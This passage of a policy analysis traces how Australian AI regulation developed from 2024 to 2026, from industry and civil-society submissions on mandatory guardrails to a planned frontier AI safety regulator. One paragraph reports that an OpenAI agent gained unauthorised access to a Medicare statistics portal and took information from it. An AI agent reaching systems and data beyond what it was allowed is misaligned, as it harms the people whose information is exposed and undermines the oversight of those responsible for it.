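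| Human Technology Institute | 2 or 3 | A minister could prohibit systems case by case | Oversight by a regulator |

### Would an AI Act duplicate existing law?

The OAIC made the duplication argument in most detail. Guardrail 3, on data, overlaps with duties under the Privacy Act to keep personal information accurate and secure, and guardrail 6, on telling people about AI, overlaps with the Act's notification rules. The Productivity Commission added that courts would have to interpret a new Act, and that a ruling in a competition case might not carry over to healthcare. The Tech Council thought a single AI regulator would concentrate expertise and discourage other agencies from developing their own. This may be the best argument against a new regulator, because privacy, consumer and discrimination agencies will have to deal with AI either way.

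Digital Rights Watch did not address duplication. It argued that amending many laws would be slow, but the Productivity Commission doubted that drafting a comprehensive AI Act would be timely either. Even the Australian Human Rights Commission conceded that an Act was "neither a panacea nor a timely solution" to the most pressing problems, and wanted parliament to keep passing narrower laws in the meantime, such as the one that had just criminalised sexual deepfakes. That is a more practical response to delay than choosing between Options 1 and 3.

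In response to concerns about duplication, CHOICE thought careful drafting could avoid overlap between an AI law and other laws, as with Australia's separate Acts for medicines, aviation, insurance and gene technology. Most of these Acts cover a recognisable industry or class of product, whereas almost any business can use AI, so the overlaps would be harder to manage. The existing Acts do show that a specialist law can operate alongside general consumer law.

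The OAIC also feared that another regulator would leave people unsure where to complain. CHOICE's digital ombudsman would address this by taking complaints and referring them to the right body, and the clearing house that Digital Rights Watch suggested might do the same. Although it chose a different option, the OAIC too wanted a way to allocate complaints among regulators, and pointed to a British forum of regulators with its own chief executive and staff. It also left open the possibility of an AI regulator later.

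### Cost, consistency and adoption

Ai Group argued that a small firm might have to divert money from research to compliance staff or consultants, while a larger competitor could absorb the cost. It gave no estimate, but the argument is plausible, and Digital Rights Watch did not answer it. Ai Group's remedies included grants, templates and a phased start, none of which would prevent the government from adopting the guardrails.

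The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, claimed in its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) that measures like those in the EU's AI Act had "already led to significant compliance costs". It cited its own report from December 2021, more than two years before the Act became law. It also blamed the Act for companies' decisions to delay or withhold models in Europe. The Act's duties did not yet apply, so at most companies were acting in anticipation of them.

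Nearly everyone in industry wanted consistency with other countries, but they drew different conclusions. The Productivity Commission argued that Australia imports most of its technology and should usually adopt international rules instead of writing its own. AIIA wanted conformity assessments to match those of the EU and Canada, but it rejected an EU-style Act. CHOICE cited consistency in support of such an Act (Option 3), because the EU had passed one and Canada was considering one. Consistency is a better argument against some of the bans that Digital Rights Watch wanted, which went further than the EU's and would have been the kind of local rule the commission wanted to avoid.

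On adoption, the Productivity Commission mainly argued that regulators should compare AI with what would happen without it. They should compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver, and a diagnostic tool in a remote town with the care patients there can get. If regulators expect zero risk, they may block a tool that would have made people safer. Digital Rights Watch did not answer this objection in October, although its request to ban high-risk uses in healthcare invites it.

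The Center for Data Innovation doubted that rules would increase adoption by building trust, arguing that trust grows with familiarity once basic rules exist. It also cited Robodebt to argue against regulating AI, though Digital Rights Watch had cited the scheme in May as a reason to do so. Robodebt sent out more than 700,000 debt notices, of which 470,000 were later found to be wrong. The Center blamed unlawful policy and poor supervision, and feared that rules aimed at AI would give a false sense of security. But the remedies it proposed (human oversight, legal checks and clear accountability) resemble several of the guardrails, so its main objection was to applying them to AI instead of to decisions in general. Digital Rights Watch had partly addressed this objection by asking for the law to cover simple automated systems as well.

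### Where the two sides parted

One disagreement was over who should check that a company had complied. AIIA opposed mandatory outside audits because there were no agreed professional standards for AI auditors and no body to enforce them. This is a reason to phase audits in, but AIIA wanted companies with the necessary capacity to be allowed to rely on their own processes. CHOICE, by contrast, said technology firms "should not be trusted to self-regulate responsibly". In its survey of 1,058 households in early 2024, 69% agreed that the government should have an independent third party assess AI products before release. The result shows support for the idea, but the question did not mention costs, so it is unclear what people would give up for it. Digital Rights Watch did not mention audits, but wanted a regulator that could demand information and intervene.

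Industry and Digital Rights Watch disagreed less about bans than the rhetoric about an EU-style Act implies. AIIA's "blacklist" contained four uses: manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, predictive policing based solely on profiling, and emotion recognition used to punish workers or students. AIIA introduced the list with a recommendation on "prohibited or restricted" uses but then called the four examples of high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether it wanted to ban them. If it did, it agreed with Digital Rights Watch on manipulation, and its list also included social scoring, which Digital Rights Watch's did not.

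The Productivity Commission and Digital Rights Watch differed over facial recognition and over what can justify a ban. The commission compared AI's harms with what would happen without it. By that comparison, if police use AI to scan every face in a public square, the loss of anonymity is entirely new harm, because nobody would otherwise be scanning them. The commission would weigh that harm against the benefit of catching suspects, and could accept the cameras if the benefit were larger. Digital Rights Watch thought human rights set a limit that such a benefit could not override, so better evidence about accuracy or cost would not settle the disagreement.

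The other lasting difference was over lawsuits. AIIA warned that the EU's product liability reforms would let courts presume that a complex product was defective or had caused the damage, which would expose companies to more claims and discourage innovation. Digital Rights Watch wanted Australia to consider making it easier for people to claim, because the exposure AIIA objected to would make companies anticipate harm. The Human Technology Institute proposed something in between. People who already had grounds to sue, such as discrimination, could add a breach of the guardrails to their case, and organisations that had complied in good faith would face less liability. This might help the woman the CV scanner marked down, but not people who had no existing claim.

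## What has happened to the demands since?

In November 2024, a Senate committee on adopting AI became the first official body to report after the consultation. Digital Rights Watch had sent the committee its May submission, and the committee agreed with the group about Option 3. The first of the thirteen recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) is "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" for high-risk AI. The committee wanted the law to define high-risk AI by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples that included general-purpose models, and to cover AI that affects people's rights at work, as the department's CV scanner does. It also recommended a right to ask how a substantially automated decision was made, a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services, and a body to monitor such decisions.

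None of the thirteen recommendations would ban a use of AI or give people a new right to claim damages. Many other organisations had also asked for the Act proposed in Option 3, so the committee's agreement does not show that Digital Rights Watch persuaded it. In their *Dissenting report*, opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds complained that "absolutely nothing" had happened for ten months, overlooking the proposals paper and the voluntary standard.

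### The Productivity Commission recommends a pause

In December 2024 the Treasurer asked the Productivity Commission for ways to raise productivity. The commission's interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (August 2025), estimated that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, though with considerable uncertainty. The commission warned that badly designed rules could reduce the gain.

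It recommended that the government pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. It said that even then, the guardrails should apply only where existing law could not deal with a harm and no technology-neutral rule was possible. Few uses would pass that test. For example, discrimination law already covers a CV scanner that marks women down, and parliament could restrict facial recognition through a privacy rule that doesn't mention AI.

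Digital Rights Watch told the Productivity Commission in September that it was worried about "under-regulation of AI businesses" (*Submission on Data and Digital Technology to Productivity Commission*, 2025). A more surprising objection came from the Law Council of Australia, the country's peak legal body. Its *Harnessing data and digital technology*, a response to the commission's interim report, opposed a comprehensive AI Act (Option 3) and agreed that AI-specific rules should be a last resort. It still opposed pausing work on the guardrails, because the technology was changing so fast. One could therefore reject Option 3 and still want the government to keep working on the guardrails.

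On privacy, the commission and Digital Rights Watch both thought that asking for consent often achieves little, and the commission called it a "tick box" exercise. But the commission opposed a right to have personal data erased, one of the 2022 review's proposals that the group wanted enacted in full. The commission's final report, released on 19 December 2025, recommended a "fair and reasonable" test in the Privacy Act, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. Digital Rights Watch had wanted a similar requirement, but the commission meant its test to gradually replace the existing privacy principles.

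### The National AI Plan leaves the guardrails out

By then the government had released its National AI Plan, on 2 December 2025, without the mandatory guardrails. In its reply to the Senate committee, tabled on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) again argued that Australia already had strong protections, so "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. It said it would update those laws as the technology changed. A new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million over four years, would test frontier AI and advise ministers and regulators, but it "will not be a regulator". The government neither accepted nor rejected the committee's call for an AI Act.

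The laws that the government named as the foundation of its plan are almost the same ones Digital Rights Watch listed in 2024, when it predicted that amending them separately would amount to inaction. The plan also did less than Option 1, which would at least have written the guardrails into those laws.

Most of the recent measures the government listed in its own reply were reviews, consultations or commitments, which gives the prediction some support. Parliament had passed a first round of privacy reform and made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, but the deepfake offence came before the submission.

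In its *Media Release* (2025), issued the same day as the plan, Digital Rights Watch welcomed the promises of more power for regulators, further privacy reform and a say for workers, but described them as aspirations. The group still wanted a separate AI law, and regulators with the money and powers to intervene before serious harm occurred. Its head of policy, Tom Sulston, said the government had "flubbed" a great opportunity. He was warmer about the guardrails than the group had been in 2024, when it found them insufficient, and called risk-management plans, testing and transparency "basic demands of any technology company". The release does not repeat the requests for bans or for a civil claim.

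### From data centres to an AI regulator

The government changed direction in July 2026, a move that Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* described as a significant shift. On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, with legislation early in 2027, and set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work. His *AI in Australia's interests* dealt mainly with infrastructure and copyright. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and companies would have to give artists control over the use of their work for training. These rules would be binding, but they would cover subjects that Digital Rights Watch had not raised in October 2024.

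Five days later, ministers published a list much closer to the group's concerns. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* were:

- a digital duty of care, requiring AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance;
- consultation on a second tranche of privacy reform;
- AI safety at work;
- options in consumer law for risks such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop sets prices using data about its customers;
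- a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies.

The legal academic Fraser (2026) welcomed the "renewed energy". Sulston discussed the government's moves on radio on 24 July, according to Green Left's *Digital Rights Watch on Albanese and AI* (2026).

In August the state and territory leaders backed the standards. The law firm Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* noted that the government also planned conditions on AI training, but that their content was unclear. A consultation paper in September gave some details. Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026) reports that the paper's proposals cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier AI, including a duty to report incidents. By late November the government had also released draft bills on privacy and the digital duty of care.

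The plan for a regulator followed a security breach. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a public-facing portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information from it. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic public inbox. It later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and legislated standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

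- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- keep up with changes in the standards.

The government has only announced that it will create the regulator, though So describes it as already established. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One was to consider criminal law reform, and the review suggested an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

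OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. The national union body, the ACTU, strongly welcomed the regulator in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could test the models and investigate incidents. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting AI training to the country. The September proposals on training will bind few companies if they train their models elsewhere, but the November standards would apply to any frontier company operating in Australia.

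Digital Rights Watch does not appear to have responded publicly to the September paper or the November announcement. The government presented the regulator as a response to the breach, and none of these announcements mentions the group's submission.

### Where each demand stands

| Demand | Law by December 2026 | Only proposed | Dropped or not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law on AI | No general AI duties | Standards for frontier AI companies and large data centres | The ten guardrails |
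| Whole-of-economy reach | Existing general laws | Nothing comparable | An AI Act covering high-risk uses (Option 3) |
| Five kinds of ban | None of the five | None of the five | All five |
| A regulator with penalties | Existing regulators only | A regulator for frontier AI companies | A regulator for high-risk uses generally |
| Redress | A right to sue over invasions of privacy | A right to ask how automated decisions are made | A civil claim for harm by AI |
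| Privacy reform | The first tranche | A second tranche, in a draft bill | The group's deadline |

Privacy reform has advanced furthest, though slowly. The election was in May 2025, so the six-month deadline Digital Rights Watch had proposed passed that November. In July 2026 the government was still consulting on the second tranche.

One part of the first tranche takes effect on 10 December 2026. If organisations covered by the Privacy Act make decisions substantially by computer that could significantly affect people, their privacy policies will have to state the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information used. A retailer that scans CVs would have to disclose this even if a recruiter reviewed the scores, since according to Neely's summary, OAIC guidance does not exempt a decision just because a human checks the output. The rule also covers simple software, as the group had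 wanted the law to do.

But the rule gives an applicant much less than the guardrails would have. She could learn from a policy on the retailer's website that it uses such tools, whereas guardrails 6 and 7 would have entitled her to hear this directly from the retailer and to complain. The Australian Government was considering a right to request meaningful information about such decisions, which might help her find out why she was rejected. But this was part of its framework for automated decisions in government services, and if the right were limited to those services, it would not help her against a retailer.

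The framework comes from the royal commission into Robodebt. It will include safeguards and transparency requirements, and it will be technology-neutral, so it could cover a fixed formula as well as a machine-learning model. This is the closest the government has come to the group's wider definition of AI, though it applies only to the government's own decisions.

No government announcement in 2026 took up Digital Rights Watch's idea of a new civil claim for harm caused by AI. The right to sue over invasions of privacy might help someone whose personal information a company has misused, but probably not an applicant who sent her information willingly. The criminal offence suggested after the Medicare breach could punish a developer but would not by itself compensate anyone.

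The five bans have made no progress either. Neither the July priorities nor the November standards would ban real-time facial recognition, the inference of sensitive characteristics or the weaponisation of AI. The government is working to ban nudification apps, but that was not one of the five bans. The digital duty of care might reduce some manipulative design, but would leave it lawful if companies took adequate precautions.

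### The new standards address a different problem

Like the regulator Digital Rights Watch asked for, the planned one could impose "significant penalties". The government has not said how large they would be, so the group's 2024 complaint about the guardrails applies again. The group also wanted a regulator that could intervene in how companies use AI and perhaps collect complaints from the public, but the government has announced one to supervise the safety and security of frontier models.

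The face-matching software behind the police cameras in the public square need not be a frontier model, and if it isn't, the standards would cover neither its developer nor the police. Even if it were, the standards would mostly require the developer to secure the model, manage its serious risks and report incidents. If the cameras identified everyone who attended a protest, as the police intended, that would not be the kind of incident the standards describe, such as "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

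The CV scanner is less clear-cut, because a software company might build it on a frontier model. The model's developer would then have duties under the standards, but the retailer would not unless the final law treated it as operating the model. That is possible, because Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes the standards as covering companies that develop and operate frontier models. The government has yet to publish its definition of a major risk, so it is unclear whether bias in hiring would count as one.

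The November standards more closely resemble the testing and disclosure duties that guardrails 4 and 9 would have placed on developers of general-purpose models. The new plan is stricter on independent assessment, because guardrail 10 left open whether developers could assess themselves. So the government now plans binding rules for a part of its original proposal that Digital Rights Watch expressed no view on in October 2024.
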